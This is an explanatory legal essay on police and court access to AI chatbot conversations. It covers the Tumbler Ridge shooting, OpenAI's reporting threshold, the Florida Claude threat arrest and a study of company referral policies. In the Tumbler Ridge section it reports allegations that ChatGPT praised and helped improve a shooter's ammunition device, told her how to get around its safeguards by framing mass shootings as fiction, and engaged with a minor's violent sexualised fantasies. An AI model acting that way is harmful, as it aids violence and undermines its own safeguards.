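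The Act doesn't require the police to tell a user about a warrant, and a judge can order the provider not to disclose it. The police can also tell the provider, by letter and without a judge's approval, to preserve an account's records for 90 days, which they can extend once for another 90.

The emergency exception lets a provider act without any legal demand. A provider may, but need not, give the contents of messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency "involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers only communications relating to the emergency, so it wouldn't justify sending the police a year of the husband's chats about money. It also covers only disclosure to the government, so OpenAI could use it to send the text of his threat to the police but not to Anna. A mediator under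 the Uniform Mediation Act could warn her directly.

The Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so courts have generally refused to let private litigants obtain the contents of messages from a provider the Act covers, and have told them to ask the other party instead. Anna's lawyer would do that anyway, since the husband can export his own chats.

#### Warrants for prompts

In New York, prosecutors used a warrant to get Richard Kim's prompts from OpenAI. Few such cases are on public record. Forbes reported another in October 2025. A man suspected of running child-abuse websites had told an undercover agent about some of his ChatGPT prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from Star Trek. Investigators obtained a federal warrant in Maine for OpenAI to identify the user who had typed them.

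AI chats are appearing in many more prosecutions. Malkin (2026), in *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence*, describes the case against Jonathan Rinderknecht, whom prosecutors accuse of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in Los Angeles. They cited his question to ChatGPT about who is at fault if a cigarette starts a fire. An arsonist preparing an excuse or a frightened smoker could ask the same question, so the transcript proves that he asked it but not why.

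The police often don't need the provider, because they find the conversation on a suspect's phone or computer. This may be why the published number of requests is still small. TechSpot reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. In the same half-year, a court in one civil lawsuit ordered OpenAI to disclose 20 million conversations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the police get a named person's chats and the publishers got anonymous ones. Still, someone who worries only about police access is probably overlooking the largest disclosure so far.

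### Everyone who typed a given phrase

Investigators use an ordinary warrant to get a suspect's records, and a reverse warrant to have a company find suspects by searching its records. EFF describes two established kinds of reverse warrant: geofence warrants, used to identify people whose phones were near a certain place at a certain time, and keyword warrants, used to identify people who searched for a certain phrase.

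Keyword warrants have helped police solve serious crimes. In 2020, arsonists burned down a house in Denver and killed five people. Police used a keyword warrant to make Google identify the accounts that had searched for the address in roughly the two weeks before the fire, which led them to three teenagers. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), Colorado's highest court allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith, but declined to approve such warrants in general.

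The equivalent for chatbots is the reverse-prompt warrant, which Christakis calls the new frontier. If someone burned down Anna's house, the police might ask OpenAI to identify everyone who had asked how to start a fire without leaving traces. The list might include her husband, along with crime novelists, insurance investigators and people who had just watched a documentary. A question about arson is a broader search term than an address, and people reveal much more about themselves to a chatbot than to a search engine.

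Such a warrant is practical only if the provider can search its logs by content. An OpenAI engineer told the court in May 2025 that the company had no system for doing this across its output logs. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had already built tools to search tens of millions of conversations for their articles. If so, OpenAI could presumably use the same tools to search for a phrase that interested the police.

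#### What Chatrie decided

The closest ruling is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data, then more detail on a shorter list, and finally the identifying details of three users, including Okello Chatrie.

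The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google store his location. This argument relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people have no constitutional protection for information they hand to a company, such as the numbers they dial. The Court refused to apply the doctrine and held that the police had carried out a Fourth Amendment search. The vote was six to three, according to Macdonald (2026), *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*. Users don't "share" their location history with Google in the ordinary sense of wanting someone to see it. The Court compared location history with emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers.

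That comparison should help chatbot users, since a chat is at least as personal as a calendar. The government's best reply is that chatbot users want the service to read what they type, whereas nobody turns on location history to tell Google something. But users want a program to read their messages and answer them, and they don't expect an employee to see them. Email companies also scan messages for spam, yet courts still treat email as private.

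Even so, *Chatrie* doesn't forbid reverse warrants. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory for defence lawyers, explains that the justices didn't decide whether the warrant in that case met the Fourth Amendment's requirements of probable cause and a specific description of what the police may search. The justices sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment*. A court might reject a warrant for everyone who typed a phrase because the police have no particular reason to suspect most of the people it would expose. But it might accept one if the phrase were unusual enough and the provider withheld the names until the police had narrowed the list.

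*Chatrie* is also in tension with Stein's January ruling that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest because they had disclosed their chats voluntarily. The Supreme Court rejected much the same argument about location data. But it was interpreting the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government, not private litigants such as newspapers. A user may therefore have a constitutional right to stop police from obtaining a chat without a warrant, but no comparable right to keep it out of a lawsuit between other parties.

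### One deleted chat

Suppose Anna's husband typed his threat to ChatGPT on 1 July 2025 and deleted the chat that night. Normally OpenAI would have scheduled the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, but Wang's order was in force, so OpenAI had to set a copy aside. The October agreement allowed it to destroy copies from European users, but he lives in the United States, so OpenAI had to keep his. A detective who heard about the threat today could ask a judge for a warrant, and nothing in the order or the agreement exempts the saved copy.

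If the husband had typed and deleted the same words on 1 December 2026, the detective would have until about the end of the month to send a preservation letter, which would stop the deletion for 90 days while the police looked for enough evidence to get a warrant. A letter sent in January would probably be too late, unless OpenAI had kept the chat for security or legal reasons.

The choice of service could also matter. Anthropic has the same 30-day period but can keep a flagged chat for two years, and in 2025 Google kept Gemini chats for three years if human reviewers had seen them. Threats are among the messages that software is most likely to flag and people are most likely to review. The chats that the police most want may therefore be kept the longest, while ordinary complaints about a marriage are deleted on schedule.

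Deletion could also hurt the husband. Anyone who expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a divorce judge might penalise him for erasing his chats.

### When the provider cannot read the conversation

A provider can meet any of these demands only if it has something readable to hand over. Meta's WhatsApp mode, launched on 13 May 2026, is designed to leave Meta with nothing readable. Christakis describes it as the first mass-market case of confidentiality that rests on a product's design instead of a company's promise.

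Ordinary end-to-end encryption can't achieve this alone. When two people exchange encrypted messages, only their phones need to read them, and the company in the middle passes along scrambled text. With a chatbot, the company's own computers have to read the message to answer it. Meta therefore processes the chat inside hardware built so that Meta itself cannot see inside. In a typical system of this kind, the user's phone first checks which program the sealed hardware is running, then encrypts the message so that only that hardware can open it. The model writes its reply inside the hardware, which encrypts the reply before sending it back.

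If this works as intended, Meta can truthfully answer a warrant or subpoena by saying that it has no readable conversation. A preservation order would save at most scrambled text, and investigators with a reverse-prompt warrant would have nothing to search. Users still have to trust the hardware, and researchers have broken into sealed chips before. The police could also seize the user's own copy, as they did in Heppner's case.

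But a company can't report a threat it can't read. If the husband had used such a service, the company would have had nothing to disclose under the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. Christakis compares the problem to the long argument over encrypted messaging, except that the provider's own system is now one side of the conversation.

That difference leaves some room for safety measures. The model inside the sealed hardware still reads the threat, so it can refuse to help, ask the husband whether he means it, or give him the number of a crisis line. The designers could also let the hardware report that an account had produced a serious threat without releasing the text, much like the narrow risk signal that OpenAI receives in some business deployments. The company could then suspend the account, but without the text it couldn't judge whether he was planning a murder or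 writing a thriller. If the hardware also released the text, a person could make that judgment, but the police could then demand the text.

Sealed conversations also hide the provider's own conduct. Jonathan Gavalas's father is suing Google over what Gemini allegedly wrote to Jonathan before he died. If the only readable record were on the user's phone, a family in the same position would have a case only if the phone survived and they could unlock it. Lawmakers who encourage these designs could require an encrypted copy that only the user, or someone the user names, can open. That would preserve evidence against the company without letting it read the conversation, but it would not warn Anna.

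## Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account that was not reported to police

A provider that can read its users' conversations still has to decide how to respond to a frightening one. In June 2025, OpenAI employees reviewed the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. The company banned her for violating its usage policy but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people.

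### What OpenAI has confirmed and what the press has reported

Most of the confirmed facts come from a letter that Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent on 26 February to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral, so OpenAI closed the account and told nobody.

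Van Rootselaar set up a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. The company discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

The Tumbler Ridge shooter was 18. She killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The attack injured another 27 people, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

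The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI employees had disagreed about the account and some had wanted the company to alert the police. O'Leary described the review in her letter but did not mention any disagreement. If the newspaper is right, those employees saw a danger before anyone was hurt, and their judgment is better evidence against the company than conclusions people reached after the shooting.

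Mother Jones, an American magazine, published two articles in the autumn about what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar, the second of which quoted unnamed sources. According to The Canadian Press, the articles allege that she used a 3D printer to make an ammunition device bearing the name "Jess", and that ChatGPT called it "super cute" and later advised her on how to make it work better. They also allege that ChatGPT told her she could get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The News International places that advice after the ban. If so, the reviewers couldn't have seen it in June, and it is evidence about the product and the missed second account, not about their decision.

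### How OpenAI changed its threshold

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI told users that if its reviewers found an imminent danger to others, "we may refer it to law enforcement" (quoted in heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*). On 28 April 2026, it wrote more firmly in *Our commitment to community safety* that "we notify law enforcement" if a user's chats point to a credible danger that someone else will soon be hurt. This sounds like a duty rather than the earlier permission to disclose, but OpenAI imposed it on itself and can rewrite it.

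The larger change is to what OpenAI counts as a risk. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may not mention the target, means and timing of planned violence. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help to assess difficult cases. She added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police.

She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and referrals to local helplines for users in distress. OpenAI would periodically check how sensitive its automated systems were to possible violence. According to the April notice, software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it with the surrounding messages and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or send the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff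 use structured criteria to assess the risk.

Anna's husband would be a fairly easy case under either set of criteria. His threat, "If Anna gets the house, I'll kill her", includes a target and a condition, so the reviewers would mainly have to decide whether he meant it. The change in criteria matters more for someone who writes about school shootings for weeks without naming a school or a date. If the rule requires those details, the police may never hear about that user, since people who plan violence have no reason to tell a chatbot the full plan.

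A looser reporting rule also means more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts full of violent talk, and that five of the users will later attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers might report one of the five and ten harmless people, so one report in 11 would be right. Under a looser rule, they might report four of the five, but also 5% of everyone else, or about 500 people. The police would then have a chance to stop three more attacks, but fewer than one report in a hundred would be about a future attacker.

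Whether that is worthwhile depends heavily on what the police do next. They could quietly check whether the person has access to guns or has worried other people, which a company can't do. But they could do serious harm themselves if they sent armed officers to the home of every distressed teenager who writes violent stories.

The threshold still includes the word "imminent", which fits this case badly because the shooting came about eight months after the review. The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent, yet OpenAI would now refer the same account. Either its staff now interpret "imminent" more loosely, or they would infer a more urgent danger from the same messages. OpenAI could make the rule clearer by publishing invented examples of conversations it would and would not refer.

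O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which suggests that the work began before the shooting. A company that lowers its threshold can apply the new one to accounts it has already banned. *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI agreed to review previously flagged cases only after the attack. If the looser criteria were already in use in the autumn, an earlier review might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar's account to the police.

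On a service with persistent memory, a ban also stops the user from getting help with an attack through that account, but a new account normally starts with an empty memory. Any warning signs the agent had stored would stay with the old account unless the company linked the two. A ban without a referral to the police can therefore leave the company knowing less about a dangerous user and the police unaware of them.

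### What a mediator or therapist could have done

The full text of the June conversations isn't public, so any comparison has to rely on what OpenAI has confirmed. The conversations included violent content serious enough for a ban, but OpenAI's reviewers found no planning they considered credible and imminent. On those facts, it isn't clear that a mediator or a therapist would have had to call the police.

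The Uniform Mediation Act would have allowed but not required a mediator to report what she said, subject to other law and any confidentiality agreement. New Jersey's duty to disclose might not have required a report either, because a mediator who heard violent scenarios but no plan might not have believed that reporting them would prevent a serious crime. Because a violent fantasy is not a threat or a plan, even the state's permission to disclose might not have covered the scenarios.

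A therapist in a state like Arizona would have had no duty without an explicit threat against an identifiable victim. In a state that permits but doesn't require disclosure, the therapist could have reported her if the danger met the state's test. A rule as broad as the original *Tarasoff* decision might have made the therapist liable for failing to recognise the danger.

The Canadian case *Smith v. Jones* (1999) is a closer comparison. A man accused of sexually assaulting a prostitute told a psychiatrist his lawyer had hired that he planned to kidnap and kill other prostitutes in one Vancouver neighbourhood. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the danger justified disclosure, even though lawyer-client privilege covered the conversation. The court looked for a clear and imminent risk of death or serious injury to an identifiable person or group. It accepted that prostitutes in one neighbourhood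 could be an identifiable group, and held that imminence required a sense of urgency but not necessarily a date.

Under that test, a psychiatrist could probably have reported a patient who described a serious plan to attack her own school, even if she hadn't chosen a day. General fantasies about mass shootings would be much weaker grounds for reporting. The decision allowed the psychiatrist in that case to disclose the danger but did not establish that he had to.

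A therapist could have done more than stay silent or call the police. He could have asked Van Rootselaar whether she had access to a gun, arranged to see her again the next day, involved her parents or sought a hospital assessment. OpenAI's reviewers had only the text, and the ban ended the conversation. The company can now do a little more of what a therapist could. Parents who link their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the system and its reviewers detect acute distress. In April OpenAI also announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults choose someone for the company to notify when they may need support. Neither feature would warn a potential victim such as Anna unless the user had chosen her.

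#### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who reads the June conversations now will know what happened later, so the warning signs will look clearer than they did then. The reviewers saw her account among many other flagged accounts, and presumably almost none of those users ever attacked anyone. The public will probably never read the other accounts, so it can't compare hers with them.

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account has the same weakness. She wrote it two weeks after the shooting, while ministers were pressing the company for answers. It shows that OpenAI considers its new criteria broad enough to cover this case, but it doesn't show that a reviewer using them in June 2025 would have picked out this account for referral.

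A fairer test would be to mix the June conversations with a few hundred similar ones, remove the names, and give them to experienced reviewers who don't know which user became violent. If most of them would have reported her to the police and only a few of the others, the decision not to report her was a bad one. If they would have reported half the sample, she didn't stand out, and a rule strict enough to catch her would have meant reporting a great many other people.

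### How Canada responded

Canadian ministers met OpenAI's representatives on 24 February, two days before O'Leary's letter. The government regarded the decision not to report the account as a failure, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that new rules could follow if the company didn't act quickly. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to include Canadian experts on privacy, mental health and policing in the company's safety decisions. He later wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

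The company made these promises under government pressure, when no law required them. The crisis protocols in the proposed Bill C-34 would not necessarily include a duty to call the police.

Two Canadian researchers, Owen and Hayes, argued against starting with such a duty. They warned that a law that put reporting first would raise privacy problems and questions under Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, while neglecting how companies design their chatbots. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, they urged the government to bring consumer chatbots under a new online-harms law with mandatory risk assessments, published plans for reducing the risks, and independent enforcement. They noted that Canada was the only G7 country with neither an online-harms law nor a digital safety regulator.

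Their point about design is persuasive if the Mother Jones reports are accurate. A chatbot that helps a user improve an ammunition device has failed before anyone has to decide whether to refer that user to police. But better design would not have settled what OpenAI should do with the account it had already flagged in June. A regulator could require companies to set and publish a threshold for referrals, and then audit a sample of the cases they did not refer. Companies would not have to report every violent conversation.

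American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. Such a broad duty works at this scale partly because the material is illegal, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do. Most violent talk is legal, and how much it matters depends almost entirely on what the user is likely to do.

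### The negligence suits

Urquhart (2026) reported in *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* that the first lawsuits had reached a California court by 29 April 2026. Those suing OpenAI and Altman for negligence now include victims' families, survivors, witnesses and the British Columbia government.

Their complaints support two theories. One is that OpenAI should have told the police about an account it had already reviewed. To accept this, a court would have to find that the company had a duty to protect people who had never used its service, probably through a special relationship like the one *Tarasoff* found between a therapist and a patient. The plaintiffs would also have to show that a report in June 2025 would probably have prevented the shooting in February 2026. That would be hard without knowing what the police would have found and what they could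 lawfully have done about it.

The other theory is that ChatGPT made the attack more likely by engaging with Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies. This theory concerns the company's own product rather than its failure to report someone else's plans, so it doesn't depend on a duty to warn. The plaintiffs would still need to prove that ChatGPT's replies contributed to the shooting.

In a separate case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It would be harder for OpenAI to argue this lack of knowledge about Tumbler Ridge, because employees had reviewed the account. OpenAI could still argue that what they read didn't reveal a plan.

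A ruling for the plaintiffs on the first theory, like Lior's proposal, could give OpenAI a reason to review fewer accounts. The company could present fewer reviews as a gain for privacy, since users are already suing it over the "strangers" who review their chats.

### Judge Corley's ruling on the chat logs

The suits have led to a ruling on secrecy but not yet on negligence. OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations under seal, so that the judge and the parties could use them but the public could not see them. On 3 December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal most of them.

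American courts presume that the public may read what litigants file. In the federal courts of the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, anyone who wants to seal a document closely connected to the merits of a case must give "compelling reasons", supported by specific facts. Documents attached to minor procedural motions need only "good cause", a lower standard. It isn't always clear which standard applies. In a brief in a copyright case, Meta (2025) cited decisions in which judges had applied different standards to requests to amend a complaint.

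Corley applied the stricter test and found that the defendants had not met it. She wrote that a "blanket" request was particularly inappropriate because the press had already published many of the conversations. Her approach is normal for her court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In another AI case, the court's *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) rejected vague claims of harm and criticized both sides for "an epidemic of oversealing". In a case against Meta, its *Order re Motion to Seal* refused to seal several exhibits in full but left room for a narrower request.

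OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley answered that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She called the reference to privacy law "vague". Nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, although the motions had been pending for more than a month.

The judge accepted only some of the narrow redactions the plaintiffs had proposed. Advice on making explosives and other weapons will stay out of public view for now, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a precise proposal for sealing it. She refused to redact possible sexual content involving a minor. She explained that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems and allegedly asked for violent sexualised fantasies. Hiding those exchanges would hide much of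 what the case is about. She ordered the release of the rest on 8 December.

Her reasoning is strong when applied to OpenAI's own interests, because a company accused of negligence shouldn't be able to use a dead user's privacy to keep its own conduct from the public. It is weaker for other people who may appear in the conversations. A classmate or relative whom Van Rootselaar described to ChatGPT may not know they appear in the logs, so their silence over one month proves little. The court could have the parties check for such passages and remove identifying details irrelevant to the case.

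Mediation law presumes confidentiality, so a judge who admits a threat as evidence leaves the rest of the session privileged. The sealing rules start from the opposite presumption, and the public can read everything except the passages that someone has given a good reason to hide. The protective order in the *New York Times* case fell between the two, because it let the publishers' lawyers read the conversations but not publish them.

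#### The Stored Communications Act

OpenAI also relied on the Stored Communications Act, which limits what providers may disclose. Corley found that the company, which had the burden of justifying secrecy, had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. This is narrower than a finding that the Act doesn't apply. OpenAI can't use the argument to keep these logs sealed unless it persuades her to reconsider or wins on appeal. Other judges don't have to follow her, and they may hear fuller arguments.

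The question is difficult because ChatGPT may not fit either kind of service that Congress wrote the Act for. One kind lets people send and receive messages, as email does, and the other stores or processes data for the public. A ChatGPT user writes to OpenAI's own software, so the company looks more like the recipient of the message than its carrier. ChatGPT does store and process what users type, but the Act protects data held by the second kind of service only if the provider has no authority to read it for other purposes. OpenAI's terms may give the company too much access to qualify.

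If higher courts decided that the Act doesn't cover chatbots, providers would have more freedom to disclose conversations. OpenAI could warn Anna directly about her husband's threat if its contracts and other privacy laws allowed it, and her lawyer could subpoena his conversations from the company. The police could no longer use the Act's procedures to demand chats, and whether they needed a warrant would depend on the Fourth Amendment. *Chatrie* supports requiring one but doesn't settle the question.

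## The Florida arrest: when a provider reports a user

Seven months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Anthropic reported a user to law enforcement. She was a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, who had allegedly told Claude she was going to attack the local sheriff's office. Most of the public account comes from her arrest report. As of early October, Anthropic had not confirmed how it handled her conversation, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

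### Two messages and an arrest

At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, the woman allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" immediately. At 1:07 the next morning, she wrote that this was the "last chance", that she was done, and that she had got a new gun that day (Dellinger, 2026, *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*).

According to the arrest report, Anthropic's software monitors chats for key phrases and threatening content. It flagged these messages as severe enough for human review, and the reviewers alerted law enforcement. Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident, and an intelligence detective from the sheriff's office took over the case.

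On those facts, the reviewers had good reason to act. The messages named a place and mentioned a weapon, whereas OpenAI says its reviewers found no credible and imminent plan in the Tumbler Ridge account. By the time the user mentioned the gun, about 20 hours had passed without an attack, so she evidently hadn't meant "now" literally. But the police could find out whether the gun existed, which Anthropic had no way to do.

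The sheriff's office was both the alleged target and the investigator. Alerting the office was the quickest way to protect the people at risk, but another police force would have been better placed to judge how serious the threat was.

Court records list a felony charge, filed on 30 September, under Florida's statute on written or electronic threats. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. The charge is an accusation and doesn't establish that she planned to shoot anyone.

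Sheriff Carmine Marceno told WINK News, a local broadcaster, that the woman said she used AI like a "diary". If he reported her accurately, that remark could help both sides, because it suggests that she wrote the messages but didn't expect anyone to read them.

### Can a diary entry be a criminal threat?

The statute, section 836.10, makes it a crime to "send, post, or transmit" a written threat to kill or injure someone or carry out a mass shooting. It applies only if the sender does so "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", as quoted in McArthur's *Felony or free speech* (2022). TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) describes the same requirement. A threat in a paper diary that stays in a drawer would not meet it.

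A prosecutor has a straightforward argument that messages to Claude meet the statute's requirement that another person may view them. The woman sent them to Anthropic's computers, where Anthropic's staff could read them and did. Because the statute says "may be viewed", the prosecutor arguably doesn't have to show that she wanted anyone to read them. The terms that led Judge Rakoff to find that Heppner's chats were not confidential would also help the prosecutor, because the company warns users in them that it may review and disclose what they type.

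The defence can answer that this reading is too broad. Employees of a cloud-storage company may be able to open a customer's private notes, and an email provider may be able to open an unsent draft. If such access were enough, almost any angry sentence saved online could be a felony. Courts usually resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and "viewed by another person" can reasonably mean viewed by someone the writer might expect to see it.

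The constitutional argument may be stronger. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars states from punishing a threat unless the speaker at least consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would find the words threatening. Someone who believed that only a program would read her words could argue that she never considered that risk. Marceno's warning that users are "never truly anonymous" doesn't show that she knew this when she typed. A prosecutor would look for evidence that she did, such as an earlier notice from Anthropic or a message in which she dared someone to call the police.

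The defence seems to have the stronger argument if the diary account is true, but a judge could read the statute's wording differently. A ruling for the prosecution would also make guilt depend on how the provider built its product. If the woman had typed the same words into a service where nobody at the company could read conversations, such as Meta's WhatsApp mode, no other person could have viewed them there.

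The setting would also matter for Anna's husband. If he spoke his threat to a mediator in Florida, he would not have sent a written record, whereas typing it to a human mediator in an online caucus would mean he had sent one to a person. If he typed it to an AI mediator, the court would face the same question as in the Claude case.

Police in Lee County have used the statute readily. By McArthur's count, they arrested at least two dozen children under it between the start of 2020 and late 2022, so an arrest under this law is weak evidence that the person was about to attack anyone.

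### The Palm Beach County case

An earlier Florida case was easier for prosecutors because the user had also written to the woman he was threatening. According to a police affidavit that TechSpot describes, Darren Zhou repeatedly told ChatGPT about plans to harm his former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, which passed the information to Palm Beach County police. The police identified the woman and found that Zhou had sent her anonymous messages after the relationship ended.

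Police arrested Zhou in May 2026 for stalking and making electronic threats. He pleaded guilty in August, and the court sentenced him to eight years of probation. The police said his ChatGPT conversations made the threats more credible. The chats helped explain what he had done to another person, so the prosecution didn't need to argue that ChatGPT or OpenAI was the audience for a threat. Because he pleaded guilty, the case doesn't settle whether the chats alone would have been enough to convict him.

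The report to the FBI probably protected the woman in a way that closing Zhou's account couldn't have, because the police could connect the anonymous messages she had received with the plans OpenAI had. She may not have known who sent the messages, and OpenAI presumably didn't know about them. A report might help Anna in the same way if her husband had been sending her messages from a number she didn't recognise.

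Successful cases like this one are also the most likely to become public, because a report that leads police to someone who was only writing fiction produces no court file. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the Claude case as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August, but nobody outside the companies knows how many others they have reported. OpenAI hasn't published a figure. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but it doesn't count the company's own referrals, according to a Tom's Hardware article excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

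### What six companies tell their users

Users can at least read what the companies say they will do. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) asked when a provider may justifiably make a proactive referral, meaning a report the authorities didn't request. They then checked how much six American companies disclose about their own rules.

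They started from Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity and divided a referral into five stages: the conversation, its detection by software, human review, the report itself, and later use by prosecutors and courts. Each stage changes who has the user's words or what those words are used for, so each needs its own justification.

The researchers set eight conditions, mostly by comparing the U.S. federal health-privacy rules, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. They called a condition "required" if no referral could be justified without it, "presumptive" if a company could depart from it only under a narrow exception published in advance, and "recommended" if it merely gave users more protection. The table applies these conditions to the provider's report in the Florida case, as the arrest report describes it.

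| Condition | Strength | The Florida report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The danger is serious harm to life or physical safety. | Required | Met. |
| 2. The harm is imminent. | Presumptive | Met, if the reviewers could take "now" at face value. |
| 3. The target is identifiable. | Presumptive | Met. |
| 4. A person decides, using facts in the conversation, and the company has published the facts that count. | Required | A person decided, but Anthropic had not published what counts. |
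| 5. Only risks to others go to the police; self-harm goes to crisis or emergency services. | Recommended | Met, since she threatened others. |
| 6. The company discloses which types of information it hands over, and sends only what is necessary. | Required | Unclear, because the public accounts don't show how much Anthropic sent. |
| 7. The state separately controls use of the words to punish the user. | Recommended | Not met. |
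| 8. The company explains its criteria and procedure beforehand, and tells the user about the report once the danger has passed. | Required beforehand; recommended afterwards | Partly met. Anthropic described when it might report, but not its procedure. |

All three bodies of law require imminence in some form, which would normally have made it a required condition under the researchers' method. They weakened it because a strict rule would miss someone who had bought a gun for an attack but not chosen a date. In such a case they would allow a report if a person confirmed both an intention to attack and a realistic chance of carrying it out. That seems right after Tumbler Ridge, though it brings back some of the guesswork that an imminence rule is meant to prevent.

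Their condition on publishing the decisive facts is harder to accept as an absolute requirement. None of the six companies met it, so on a literal reading even OpenAI's report about Zhou was unjustified. It makes more sense as a duty a company owes to all its users. A company that breaks this duty deserves criticism, but should still call the police about a man planning to hurt his former girlfriend.

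#### How they read the documents

In October 2026, Cheon and colleagues collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, including privacy policies, terms of service and safety notices. Three of the researchers independently judged eight items for each company, for a total of 48 judgments. They left out the condition on later punishment because only the state can meet it, and they counted notice before a report and notice after it as separate items.

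At first, all three agreed on 40 of the 48 judgments, or 83%. They then adopted a rule that a document specifically about referrals overrides a general privacy policy, and reviewed the seven judgments it affected. After that, all three agreed on 41, or 85%, and they settled the rest by majority.

That is decent agreement for reading vague corporate prose, but the documents are less clear than it suggests. All three judges agreed about notice after a referral, for example, but they only had to see that no company mentioned it. They agreed on whether companies limit the information they send for only three of the six companies. The judges had also helped write the study and worked from the same guidelines, so outsiders might read the documents differently.

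#### What the companies disclose

OpenAI disclosed the most. Only its safety notice limited reports to imminent physical danger to others and explained that trained staff assess a case first. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. But its general privacy policy allows it to share data with governments to protect its rights and property. OpenAI hasn't told users which document prevails. If the privacy policy does, no company in the study had a narrow rule for sharing user data.

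Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property", and its consumer terms reserve a right to report users "at our sole discretion". A third document, on government requests, mentions emergencies that may result in "imminent physical harm or death". Dellinger thought Anthropic applied this third test in Florida. Cheon and colleagues read it as covering only responses to official requests, and the Florida report was not a response to one. A user couldn't tell from the three documents which rule applied to her.

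Microsoft may report emergencies and crimes against itself, its staff or its customers, but it was the only company to say that it limits what it sends. Meta lists seven situations, including emergencies, fraud and violations of its terms. Google and xAI describe only general purposes, such as protecting safety, rights and property, and don't name the police as a recipient in those provisions.

None of the six companies requires an identifiable target before reporting a user, or promises to tell the user afterward. Five have a policy of notifying users when a government asks for their data. A user may therefore hear about a subpoena for her account but not about a report the company made on its own initiative.

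These findings concern what companies publish, and their practice may be better. For example, the arrest report describes a human review in the Florida case that Anthropic doesn't promise in its documents. Companies' practice could equally be worse than what they publish, and users can't check.

### Preventing harm and punishing words

Cheon and colleagues' most useful proposal is to keep reporting a user's words to prevent harm separate from prosecuting the user for them. A company may be right to tell the police about a threat, but that doesn't settle whether the state should be able to convict someone for typing it.

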